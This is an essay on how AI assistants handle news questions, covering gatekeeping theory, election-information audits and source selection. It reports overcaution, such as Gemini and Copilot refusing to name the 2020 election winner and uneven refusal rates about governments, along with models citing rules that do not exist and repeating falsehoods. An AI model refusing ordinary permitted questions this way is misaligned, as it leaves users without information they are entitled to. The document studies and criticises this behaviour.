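# How much editorial judgment an AI assistant should exercise when answering about the news

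## Where an assistant makes editorial choices, and three views of how it should make them

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or Grok, that answers questions in its own words. Many people now ask these assistants about the news, for example who won an election, whether a ceasefire is holding or why a share price fell. To answer, an assistant has to decide what to treat as true, what to include and emphasise, and how to word it. Journalists call these choices editorial judgment, and the term also fits software that makes them, even if its developer didn't intend to build an editor.

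People disagree about how much editorial judgment an assistant should exercise. Some want it to pass on what news outlets report and let the reader judge. Others think mistakes about the news do enough harm that an assistant should often hold back. A third group wants it to say what the evidence supports and explain its reasoning. All three views draw on arguments that journalists and their critics had decades before AI assistants existed.

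### How an assistant builds a news answer

An assistant's language model is trained on material that stops at a fixed date, its knowledge cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, which the company released on 9 June 2026. The model therefore lacked more than four months of news on the day it was released.

What the assistant does about later events depends partly on its system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model before the user's first message. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs Claude to offer the latest information it has, note that this may be outdated, and point the user to web search. Claude is to neither confirm nor deny claims about events after May 2026 that it cannot check by searching. The prompt also includes news about Anthropic itself, which suspended access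 to two of its models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Claude could not have learned this from its training, so its starting account comes from the company involved, which wrote the dates into the prompt and linked to its own statement. Claude is to confirm the events, describe the controls fairly without offering an opinion, and look for newer information when it can search.

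For most news, the assistant relies on retrieval, which means it searches the web or a licensed archive and reads pages before it answers. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes the steps. ChatGPT may start a search by itself when a question would benefit from current information, or the user can request one. It then typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries for outside search providers. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might write its own query, "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and follow up with another, "CHS-114 conference 2025". The user's approximate location and facts ChatGPT has stored from earlier conversations with the user can also shape the queries.

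The last step differs most from older ways of finding news online. According to TechTarget's *ChatGPT search*, a search engine displays a series of links, while ChatGPT search returns a concise summary. Someone scanning ten headlines can see which outlets disagree, but someone reading a one-paragraph summary learns of the disagreement only if the summary mentions it. The summary usually comes with links, but OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to check the cited page.

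### The five decisions

Editorial judgment enters this process at five points.

The assistant's first editorial choice is whether to answer at all. A polite reply that only sends the user to another site is also a refusal. The second is which sources to read and rely on, which starts with how it words the search query. The third is what to state as fact in its own voice and what to attribute to whoever made the claim. The fourth is wording. "Resigned", "quit under pressure" and "abandoned the post" can all describe the same event, but they leave different impressions. The fifth is how much of the basis for its answer to show, including links, reasons, doubts and the time of the last search.

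The assistant makes only some of these decisions itself. Engineers made some of them during training, and the company made others in the system prompt. Publishers also influence them, since a website is eligible for ChatGPT's search results only if it lets OpenAI's crawler in. The decisions also affect one another. For example, if an assistant reads only government websites, that choice largely determines what it will state as fact about the government.

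### Three positions

A *neutral conduit* passes on what sources report, with attribution, and does not decide which of them is right. Its appeal is modesty, since a company whose product serves people of every party does not judge their disputes. A *cautious gatekeeper* declines, delays or redirects news questions where an error or bias would do harm. Its defenders can argue that an assistant may repeat one mistake in many conversations before anyone notices. A *transparent authority* says what the evidence supports and shows its sources, reasons and doubts. It will sometimes be publicly wrong, which its defenders accept in order to tell the user more.

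| Decision | Neutral conduit | Cautious gatekeeper | Transparent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to answer | Answer whenever outlets have reported on the matter | Decline, wait or redirect when a mistake could do harm | Answer, and say how far the evidence reaches |
| Which sources to use | A wide range, with no ranking by merit | A short list of vetted outlets and official bodies | The best placed and most reliable, with the reasons for preferring them |
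| What to state as fact | That a source made a claim | Only what is officially confirmed or beyond dispute | Whatever the evidence supports, with a degree of confidence |
| How to word it | Close to the sources' own terms | Brief and bland | Plain, including when one side is wrong |
| What to show | The name and link behind each claim | Where to look instead | Sources, reasons, doubts and what would change the answer |

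A company could combine these views, for example by building an assistant that acts as a gatekeeper on election night and as an authority on vaccine rumours.

The conduit view is harder to carry out than it looks, because an assistant that reads six pages out of thousands has made a selection before it passes anything on. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models pairs of news stories that meant the same thing but carried the names of different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would have had no favourites, but several models, especially the larger ones, consistently preferred some outlets to others. The form of the name also mattered. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its ordinary name and 53% of the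 time under its handle on the social network X. Instructing models to set their source preferences aside mostly did not work. These were small models, well behind the best of late 2026, and picking the better of two stories is a different task from answering a question, so the percentages may not carry over, though any assistant would still have to choose which reports to use.

### One question, three answers

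Suppose a user asks whether the country's finance minister has resigned. The assistant searches and finds a news agency report of the resignation that cites two unnamed officials. It also finds a denial from the finance ministry and a partisan website that repeats the agency's story and adds that police have arrested the minister.

A neutral conduit would write something like this:

> A news agency, citing two unnamed officials, reports that the finance minister resigned this morning. The finance ministry denies the report. Another website reports that police have arrested the minister.

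A cautious gatekeeper:

> I can't confirm reports about the finance minister because the situation is still developing. The finance ministry's website or a national broadcaster should have the latest information.

A transparent authority:

> It is possible but unconfirmed. The best evidence is a news agency report that cites two unnamed officials. The ministry denies it, which deserves some weight, though a ministry may also want to control when such news comes out. One partisan site says police have arrested the minister. It gives no source, and I found no police statement or other report supporting it, so I would disregard it for now. I last searched at 11:05. A statement from the minister or the prime minister would settle the question.

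Every sentence of the conduit's answer is true, but the answer puts an unsupported claim of arrest beside a report with two sources, and a hurried reader may believe both. This is false balance, which means presenting claims as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The conduit would have to make the kind of judgment it means to avoid in order to leave the arrest out or call the website partisan.

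The gatekeeper spreads no rumour and defames nobody, but it withholds a report that anyone could find on the agency's site. One of the two places it recommends is a party to the dispute, and a user who follows that link finds only the denial.

If the minister confirms the resignation by noon, all three answers hold up. If the agency withdraws its story, the conduit's answer was still accurate when it was given, and the gatekeeper still committed to nothing. The authority called the agency's report the best evidence available and now looks worse for relying on it, although a user can see from the stated reasons where the answer went wrong. The rumoured arrest is a harder problem for the authority, because it had to repeat the rumour to dismiss it, and some users will have first heard it there.

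### Mr. Gates and his box of rejected stories

Wallace (2017) traces the word "gatekeeper" in the study of news to the social scientist Kurt Lewin, who in 1947 described how food gets to the family table. Lewin called the routes from the shop or the garden to the table "channels", and each decision along them a "gate" that somebody controls.

David Manning White, a journalism researcher, applied the idea to a newsroom in *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964), first published in 1950. He recruited the wire editor of a Midwestern morning paper with a circulation of about 30,000 and called him Mr. Gates. For one week in February 1949, the editor kept every agency dispatch he did not print. Each night, after his pages had closed, he wrote on each one why he had rejected it. He used 1,297 of the roughly 12,000 column inches of copy he received, about a tenth.

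Some of the notes were blunt, such as "He's too Red", "Never use this", and "Don't care for suicides". In one story, a cardinal complained that news agencies were not giving sources for their daily reports on the trial of another cardinal, József Mindszenty. All three agencies sent the complaint over the wire, and Mr. Gates rejected it each time, twice as propaganda. He later told White that he was prejudiced against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". His paper ran the trial story prominently that week without reporting that anyone had questioned its sourcing.

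White concluded that the selection of news is "highly subjective", but his own tally is more mixed. Of 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories, 423 dismissed a story as not worth printing, while 640 concerned space or timing, and in 172 cases the editor was mostly waiting for a later or fuller version. An ordinary editor therefore used the cautious gatekeeper's practice of delay for about one rejection in eight. The study covered only one editor for one week, and he was explaining his choices after the fact. In 1956, Walter Gieber studied sixteen wire editors in Wisconsin and found them "passive", with no truly critical examination of the copy that came in. This is a difficulty for the view that an assistant should be a conduit, because editors who do not judge the news still print a selection of it, and the agencies that supply them have made most of the choices.

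### Objectivity, and the case for disclosure

The conduit's rule of reporting claims without ruling on them resembles what many people mean by objective journalism. But American journalists only started calling their work objective in the 1920s, according to Streckfuss in *Objectivity In Journalism*, and at first the word meant a rigorous method of inquiry modelled on science. The method was meant to counter the emotionalism and jingoism of the press, not to keep journalists neutral between speakers. By that older meaning, the transparent authority is better described as objective than the conduit is.

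The procedure had changed by the time the sociologist Gaye Tuchman observed a large city newspaper for a 1972 article. In *La objetividad como ritual estratégico*, the Spanish edition of that article, she called objectivity a strategic ritual, a set of routines that protect journalists from libel suits, missed deadlines and angry superiors, whether or not they bring anyone closer to the truth. The four routines she identified are presenting conflicting claims, adding supporting facts, putting other people's opinions in quotation marks, and placing the most important facts first.

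Her main example resembles the finance minister case. A senator says that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in one type of missile. The reporter cannot check this before the deadline but can establish that the senator said it, and journalists treat "X said A" as a fact even when A is false. So the reporter asks the defence secretary, who calls the claim untrue, and prints both statements. Over the following days a general, a peace campaigner and a government spokesman add their own claims. Readers now have five claims that they cannot verify, all presented as equally valid, and Tuchman thought this invited them to believe whichever they already preferred.

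Attribution can also carry the writer's own opinion. Tuchman watched a reporter press a clergyman about a federal prosecutor's treatment of his group until the clergyman called it cruel. The reporter later explained that he wanted the quotation so he would not have to call the prosecutor cruel himself. An assistant that chooses which of twenty quotations to pass on can convey an opinion in the same way, intentionally or not.

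Tuchman's observations also raise a problem for the transparent authority. Editors at the paper decided what counted as a fact partly by whether it made sense to them, and they cut what did not. One cut a political reporter's line that President Johnson had done badly in the 1968 New Hampshire primary, and scoffed at the reporter's bet that Johnson would not run again. Johnson withdrew that March. A system that weighs claims by their plausibility will tend to repeat this error, because surprising events look implausible until they happen. Journalists can investigate a doubtful claim themselves. When a landlord said that workmen were repairing a boiler in a freezing building, one of Tuchman's editors telephoned the building and learned that nobody was there. An assistant that only searches and reads cannot do this, so it depends on someone else having checked.

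The press critic Jay Rosen attacks the detached stance, which he calls the "view from nowhere". In a debate recorded in notes by the internet writer David Weinberger on his site, Joho the Blog, Rosen argues that audiences increasingly distrust reporters who claim to have no standpoint, and that journalists should say where they are coming from so that readers can judge their work accordingly. Objectivity, as defended in the same notes, involves more than acting as a conduit, because journalists must establish the facts, set out the range of opinion and make a first assessment of which arguments are most rigorous, while keeping their own opinions private.

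Weinberger also argued for disclosure, in Joho the Blog's *Transparency is the new objectivity* (2009). He said objectivity had let readers who trusted a newspaper end their inquiry there, and he attributed this to paper, on which following up a footnote takes time and often fails. Online, a writer can link to the evidence, and readers can see the sources, disagreements and values behind a conclusion. Weinberger accepted relying on authority where knowledge is settled and not worth arguing about, but he wanted transparency for analysis and context, where people still disagree.

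His argument is somewhat hard to apply to AI assistants. A fluent answer encourages readers to stop there, much as the trusted newspaper did, and the links beneath it help only those who open them. It is also unclear what an assistant should disclose in place of a reporter's politics. The nearest equivalents are its sources and its instructions. Anthropic publishes its instructions for Claude, which include being cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics. Rosen might welcome the disclosure, but he criticises this kind of reticence.

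### Machines as gatekeepers

Researchers were asking what standard to apply to machines that select news before AI assistants wrote news answers. For *What kind of news gatekeepers do we want machines to be?*, Nechushtai and Lewis (2019) had 168 people search Google News from their own accounts for Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign and record the first five stories for each. Users with different politics in different states got very similar results, which is evidence against the fear that such systems show different people entirely different news. Five news organisations supplied 49% of all the recommendations. Whether that is good depends on whether one wants a gatekeeper to provide a shared body of news or a wide choice of it. Nechushtai and Lewis point out that there is no agreed standard for human gatekeepers, which makes judging machines "doubly complicated".

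Google News ranked stories that journalists had written, whereas an assistant also writes the story. *Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) applied gatekeeping theory to AI systems that write stories. It tested four AI agents built on the same model, with the same search tools, that differed only in how they organised the work. Each agent was given 50 journalism tasks, from checking a single claim to investigative research. The agent that split the work between a researcher, a writer and an editor scored highest on accuracy, at 84.7% against 70.6% for the lowest, but with one attempt per task, the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

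The simplest design, a single model working straight through, left a record of the sources it considered, so Kraishan and colleagues could calculate that it rejected 71.7% of them. They compare this with the selectivity of human editors like Mr. Gates. The designs built on ready-made software frameworks filtered sources inside layers of code that obscured the process, so for those the researchers had no record like Mr. Gates's box of rejected stories.

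## Deciding whether to answer

The cautious gatekeeper looked unhelpful in the finance minister example. The case for caution is stronger when the question concerns an election, a war or an accusation against a named person, because a later correction may not undo the damage from a wrong answer.

### The case for holding back

Voting is the gatekeeper's best example, since a voter who learns the right deadline a day late has lost the chance to vote. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six models 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and Spanish (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Analysts checked the answers against official sources and found that 12% of those in English and 18% of those in Spanish were outdated or wrong in ways that could mislead a voter. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November 2026, a day late. The researchers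 chose states partly for their recent rule changes and lawsuits, so the national rate is probably lower.

Other tests have produced very different figures. States United's *AI and Elections* examined 402 answers collected from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in early 2026 and found no verifiable factual errors, though many answers were incomplete. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. These studies asked different questions, so they don't show whether assistants are getting better or worse. But even a low error rate affects many voters if millions of them ask.

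The gatekeeper also argues that early reports are often wrong. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users falsely claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane entering Iran, and the Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au both advanced the claim. Six days after it first appeared, Talbot and Olson (2025) asked 11 chatbots about it for *AI False Claims Monitor*, an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, and six of the chatbots repeated it as fact. A short list of vetted outlets would not have helped much, because NewsGuard gave News.com.au a perfect reliability score. Waiting might have helped, but six days is already a long time to withhold an answer about a war.

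Another reason an assistant's errors about named people are hard to correct is that they appear in private conversations. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a minister is under arrest, the minister can see the story and demand a correction. If an assistant makes the same error, the minister may never find out, and has no way to reach the people who read it.

The gatekeeper also argues that silence avoids taking sides, but it does so only if both sides see silence as neutral. When one side disputes a result that courts and officials have settled, declining to state it helps that side.

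### Four ways of holding back

These arguments support different amounts of restraint. An assistant can refuse and offer nothing else. It can redirect the user to an official source, or wait for confirmation before it passes on a claim. It can also answer and state a limitation, such as how recent its information is or how weak the evidence is.

Refusing outright is rarely the right response to a news question, because it leaves the user with no information and no better place to look. Redirecting the user works well when an official body has the answer and the assistant does not. For example, a polling place depends on the voter's address, so the best reply is a link to the state's lookup tool. In the States United study, ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers about polling places, but in only 33.6% of its answers to other voting questions.

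An assistant that redirects users also has to tell them which source to use. In February 2026, partway through that study, Google's search summaries began to answer many election questions with only a list of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the share of responses that recommended an official state site fell from 55.6% to zero, because there was no longer any text to recommend one.

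Waiting to answer makes sense when a claim has little support, would badly harm someone if it were false, and can be left for a few hours. When credible evidence exists but doesn't settle the matter, it is better to answer and say what remains uncertain.

In the finance minister example, the assistant should do two of these. It should report the resignation as unconfirmed and include the ministry's denial. It should wait on the unsourced arrest claim and leave it out unless the user asks. This also keeps the transparent authority from spreading the rumour in order to dismiss it.

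### What the companies have done

Google adopted some of the broadest restrictions. In March 2024, TechCrunch reported that the company had begun to limit Gemini's answers about elections in every country holding one. Before the US election that November, Google extended the limits to several other products, including its AI search summaries, and explained that the technology can make mistakes "as it learns or as news breaks". Gemini responded to many of these questions with a link to Google Search.

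The limits covered much more than voting deadlines. Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot would not say who won the 2020 US presidential election, as The Decoder reported, and Gemini avoided questions about election results worldwide. Gemini also declined to answer questions about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump under the same policy, according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. The policy covered this major news event only because the victim was a candidate. In 2025, after the election, Gemini still often refused to answer election questions or identify political figures, according to AIChief's *Google Maintains Strict Limits on Gemini’s Political Responses*.

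Google has since changed course on voting information. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced that Gemini and Google's AI search products would provide polling places and registration deadlines from state and local governments and the nonprofit Democracy Works, along with live results from the Associated Press. Google still relies on the gatekeeper's short list of sources but no longer refuses to answer, at least for these questions. The announcement does not cover how Gemini handles other political questions.

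Microsoft tried something similar, with less visible success. Election Law Blog's *Google and Microsoft's AI Chatbots Refuse to Say Who Won* quotes Copilot's reply to a question about the 2020 election, "Looks like I can't respond to this topic", which was followed by advice to search. Copilot now answers voting questions. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR report, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots in October 2026 and found that a quarter of Copilot's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date. Across all seven chatbots, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter.

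Anthropic has Claude answer election questions but also directs users to another source. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes a banner that appears on Claude.ai when someone asks about voter registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. For the US midterms, the banner sends users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service run by Democracy Works. Anthropic also tested how often Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms. On more than 600 prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time.

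Searching did not make the answers reliable. Bot Mutiny describes an October test in which Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to a third of the voting questions, and gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. A voter who followed the banner might have caught the error, but the banner doesn't help someone who trusts the answer without following it.

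Companies still use refusal as a quick fix for errors. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county and found invented races and wrong candidates. After they contacted Amazon, the company paused its Alexa+ assistant's ability to write voter guides.

### Do refusals hold down falsehoods?

NewsGuard's audits offer the best-known evidence that they do. For each audit, its analysts choose false claims that are spreading at the time, usually ten, and write three prompts about each. One is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates someone trying to produce propaganda. With ten claims and ten chatbots, this gives 300 responses, 30 for each chatbot. The analysts record whether each response repeats the claim, debunks it or does neither, which they call a non-response.

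According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots' non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while repeated falsehoods rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff". It says that when chatbots gained web search, they stopped declining questions and began to draw on unreliable pages, some of which propagandists had published for chatbots to use.

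This explanation looks incomplete given the monthly audits from the same summer. Talbot and Olson's audit covered June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covered the following month. The last column below gives falsehoods as a share of answers, excluding non-responses.

| Audit | Repeated the falsehood | Non-response | Debunked it | Falsehoods among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
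| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

If the chatbots of 2024 had answered every prompt and made errors at the same rate as on the ones they did answer, they would have repeated falsehoods 26% of the time. On that assumption, the end of refusals accounts for about 8 points of the 17-point rise, or roughly half. The true share could be larger, because the chatbots may have declined the hardest questions.

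Between July and August 2025, non-responses fell by 5 points and falsehoods rose by 15, so the drop in non-responses can explain at most 5 points of the increase. The August audit also used different claims and one fewer chatbot, and with only ten claims, a few difficult ones can change the result considerably.

The figures for individual chatbots also vary too much for a single explanation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the rate at which Claude repeated falsehoods did not change over the year, while Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%, or about three more responses out of 30. Perplexity's rose from zero to 46%, according to Dataconomy (2025). Perplexity had been search-based since its launch, so gaining web search cannot explain its increase.

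NewsGuard (2025) counts non-responses as failures along with falsehoods, and by that measure the chatbots improved, from a 49% failure rate in 2024 to 35% in 2025. As refusals disappeared, debunks rose by 14 percentage points and falsehoods by 17. Whether the change was good depends on how much worse it is to mislead one user than to leave another without a correction, and the gatekeeper thinks it is much worse.

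The audits test only false claims, so they cannot measure what users lose when an assistant declines to confirm true news. Two of the three prompts also push the chatbot towards the falsehood. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this by saying that real users and propagandists write such prompts. That is fair, but including these prompts means that 35% is not the error rate for ordinary questions. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells data that AI companies use to build guardrails.

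Later results don't continue the rise. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated falsehoods a little more than 28% of the time in January 2026. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda. The chatbots debunked it about three-quarters of the time on average, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). That test left out the prompts that imitate propagandists, so it was probably easier.

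### What a refusal costs

A user who gets no answer may turn to a worse source. In the July test, the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, even though NPR judged search leniently, counting a failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. For questions like these, Gemini's old practice of sending people to search would probably have left them worse off. This is an inference, because the test did not follow real users after a refusal. The test also covered only propaganda, in English, so it provides little evidence about voting deadlines, where the official website is usually the better source.

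Refusals can also make an assistant look more accurate than it is. In the voter guides that Schaul and Duncan collected, the chatbots failed to name the voter's congressional district 48% of the time. When they named one, it was wrong 22% of the time. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the fewest wrong districts, but only because they usually named none. If auditors count only errors, a company can improve its score by having its assistant say less.

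Refusing requests about some subjects more often than others is a form of bias. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of requests about five places where people can criticise the authorities freely, and 34% of requests about five countries that punish such criticism. The researchers sent the requests from Australia, where none of those countries' laws apply.

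Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests in the first group and 59% in the second, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none in either. These were writing tasks, and the gap did not appear when the researchers asked for opinions about the same governments, so it may not carry over to news questions. But the gap does show how a rule that sounds neutral can protect some governments more than others. Some models responded that they never criticise named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

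### When the state requires silence

Chinese law requires AI services to refuse some requests. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a service to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from human rights reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored.

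The four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, while the models from outside China refused between zero and 2.8%. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which counts against the idea that weaker technology or different customers explain it. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate also came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the difference, and most of the models they tested date from 2023.

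A user who saw only one of these refusals could not have told why the model refused. ChatGLM, a Chinese model, apologised and said that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". That sounds like a company's policy of neutrality, and it is more polite than Copilot's reply about the 2020 election. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a refusal also leaves no public trace. Other people can notice and count the posts that a social platform removes, but only the user who asked sees the refusal.

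Researchers can still detect a pattern by changing one detail at a time. Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or an invented place, and the Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version about China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to criticise, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not explain these differences. The second matches earlier research on Chinese censorship of social media, which tolerates a good deal of complaint but suppresses attempts to organise.

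Such filters can also block questions that have nothing to do with politics. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five financial questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Chinese models refused in only 18 of 23,736 attempts, and whether they refused depended partly on which company's service the researchers used to reach them.

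Refusing to answer is arguably not the worst form of censorship. A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing, whereas one Chinese model told Pan and Xu that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, was a Japanese scientist. But to tell caution from censorship, the user also needs to know the reason for a refusal. Asking the assistant is not enough, since the Oversight Board found that models cite rules that do not seem to exist. The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a government request or a company policy has shaped a refusal, and to name the country concerned.

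### Anthropic's objection and the gatekeeper's reply

Anthropic does not treat declining to answer as a safe default. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) says that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that the risks of too much caution are as real as those of harmful or dishonest answers. It also says that a model required to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person asking. A rule to answer every news question with "check official sources" could have the same effect. Anthropic has also called deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

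The gatekeeper has a good defence of saying "I don't know" when the evidence is poor. A plain refusal isn't vague, because the user knows the question hasn't been answered, and it isn't cowardly, because the assistant has no well-founded view to hide. But this defence doesn't cover Copilot and Gemini, which in 2024 would not name the winner of an election held four years earlier.

The constitution gives the gatekeeper a better reply. Askell and colleagues accept that being unhelpful is sometimes justified despite its drawbacks, and they favour clear rules over case-by-case judgment when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. Errors about registration deadlines are that severe. A company could require its assistant to take every deadline from an official feed and to give none when the feed has no entry. Such a rule is easy to defend after a test in which Claude got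 one in three voting questions wrong.

The same reasoning does not justify silence about disputed election claims, because the models handle those fairly well. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions about voting machines, mail-in fraud and similar topics, no model affirmed the false claim more than 4% of the time in English. The same models were much less reliable on dates, deadlines and identification rules, which are undisputed and available from any election office.

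## Choosing which sources to read and cite

An assistant acting as a neutral conduit would draw on a wide range of outlets, name them, and leave readers to decide which to believe. The case for this approach is strongest in the choice of sources, because a company that picks sources by merit has to judge thousands of publishers, including some it does business with.

### Why leave the judging to readers

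Nobody has given AI companies the authority to judge between news outlets. Someone who asks about a strike hasn't asked what the AI company thinks of the newspapers covering it, and probably doesn't know that it has a view. A company that ranked outlets by merit would also have a conflict of interest, since some publishers sell AI companies articles and others sue them. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) notes that no Canadian news organisation had reached a licensing deal comparable to those in the United States and Britain, and that the major Canadian publishers were suing instead.

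A bad ranking could also do more damage than a bad editor. When one newspaper wrongly distrusts a source, its rivals may still run the story, but an assistant applies the same preferences in every conversation. Switching to another assistant may not help, because Khan and colleagues found that the models with strong preferences among outlets largely agreed on which ones they preferred.

An outlet's reputation is also a weak guide to any particular story. A small local paper may have the only reporter in the council chamber, while a famous one may print an agency dispatch it hasn't checked. Local readers sometimes know this better than an assistant does, and they can use that knowledge if the answer says who reported what. Naming the outlet also lets anyone check whether it did report the story.

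Readers often can't see whose reporting they are getting, though all of this assumes that they can. Bridgman and Owen asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 Canadian articles from February 2026, with web search switched on. About half of the responses (52%) linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Gemini named one in 2% of its responses and ChatGPT in 54%. Someone who defends the assistant as a conduit can fairly reply that the products are at fault, not the principle. When the researchers asked for sources directly, the rates rose, ranging from 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude.

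Information a model learned in training is harder to attribute, because there is often no identifiable source to credit. Bridgman and Owen also switched search off and asked about 2,267 Canadian stories. For events before their training cutoffs, the models showed at least partial knowledge in 74% of responses, and 92% of those gave no source. The researchers could not tell from the models' behaviour whether the knowledge came from newspapers, news agencies or Wikipedia.

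Attribution can also be wrong. In NPR and NewsGuard's July 2026 test of foreign propaganda, one question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point, but the magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated Le Point. A conduit relies on phrases like "Le Point reports", but to use that one truthfully, the assistant would have had to judge whether the video was genuine.

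### How pages drop out before the model reads them

An assistant starts selecting sources when it words the search query. If it turned the question about the finance minister into "finance minister resigns", it would mostly find pages reporting a resignation and might miss the ministry's denial. Running several searches reduces this risk. Google told NPR that its AI summaries can combine results from multiple related searches.

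The language of a question can also affect the answer. NPR describes a study in the journal *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The researchers attributed this to the government's control of Chinese-language media, and found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A search only in the language of a controlled press would probably have a similar problem. Searching in more languages can help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about false stories that had been debunked only in Turkish; a chatbot found the debunking and summarised it in English.

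An assistant can only find pages in its search provider's index, and on obscure subjects there may be very few. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots had only basic facts about Lloyd and missed the campaign's focus on small businesses, so Lloyd published questions and answers on the campaign website. The chatbots' answers later connected the candidate's personal history to those policy goals. This was legitimate campaigning and probably gave voters a fuller answer, but it also shows how easily one interested party can supply most of an assistant's information about a minor race that few other pages cover.

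Publishers then remove some pages by blocking AI companies' crawlers. The best evidence on this comes from *Revealed* (2026), a report by the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), which put 100 randomly generated news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used the BBC, Britain's most popular and most trusted news outlet, as a source. But Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used the BBC for 52.5% of the queries that produced a summary, and Perplexity used it for 36%.

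This pattern is unlikely to reflect a judgment about the BBC's quality. The BBC has sought to block AI companies from its content, and an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* said the company respects that choice. According to Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026), Perplexity cited the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers. The BBC had threatened Perplexity with legal action the year before. Google owns both Gemini and AI Overviews, so the difference between them probably reflects the terms on which each gets its pages. Britain's News Media Association, which represents publishers, wants the competition regulator to stop Google using its dominance to make publishers supply content to its AI tools for free.

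The effect of licensing is harder to isolate. The Guardian, which has licensing agreements with AI firms, appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's responses, while the Telegraph appeared in 4% and the Daily Mail in none. But the Guardian was also Gemini's most common source, at 53%, and its website has no hard paywall, so it would be easy to retrieve without a deal. Researchers would need to compare how often assistants cited the same outlet before and after it signed a deal to separate these explanations. In Canada, assistants often linked to news sites without a licence, which suggests that one is not necessary.

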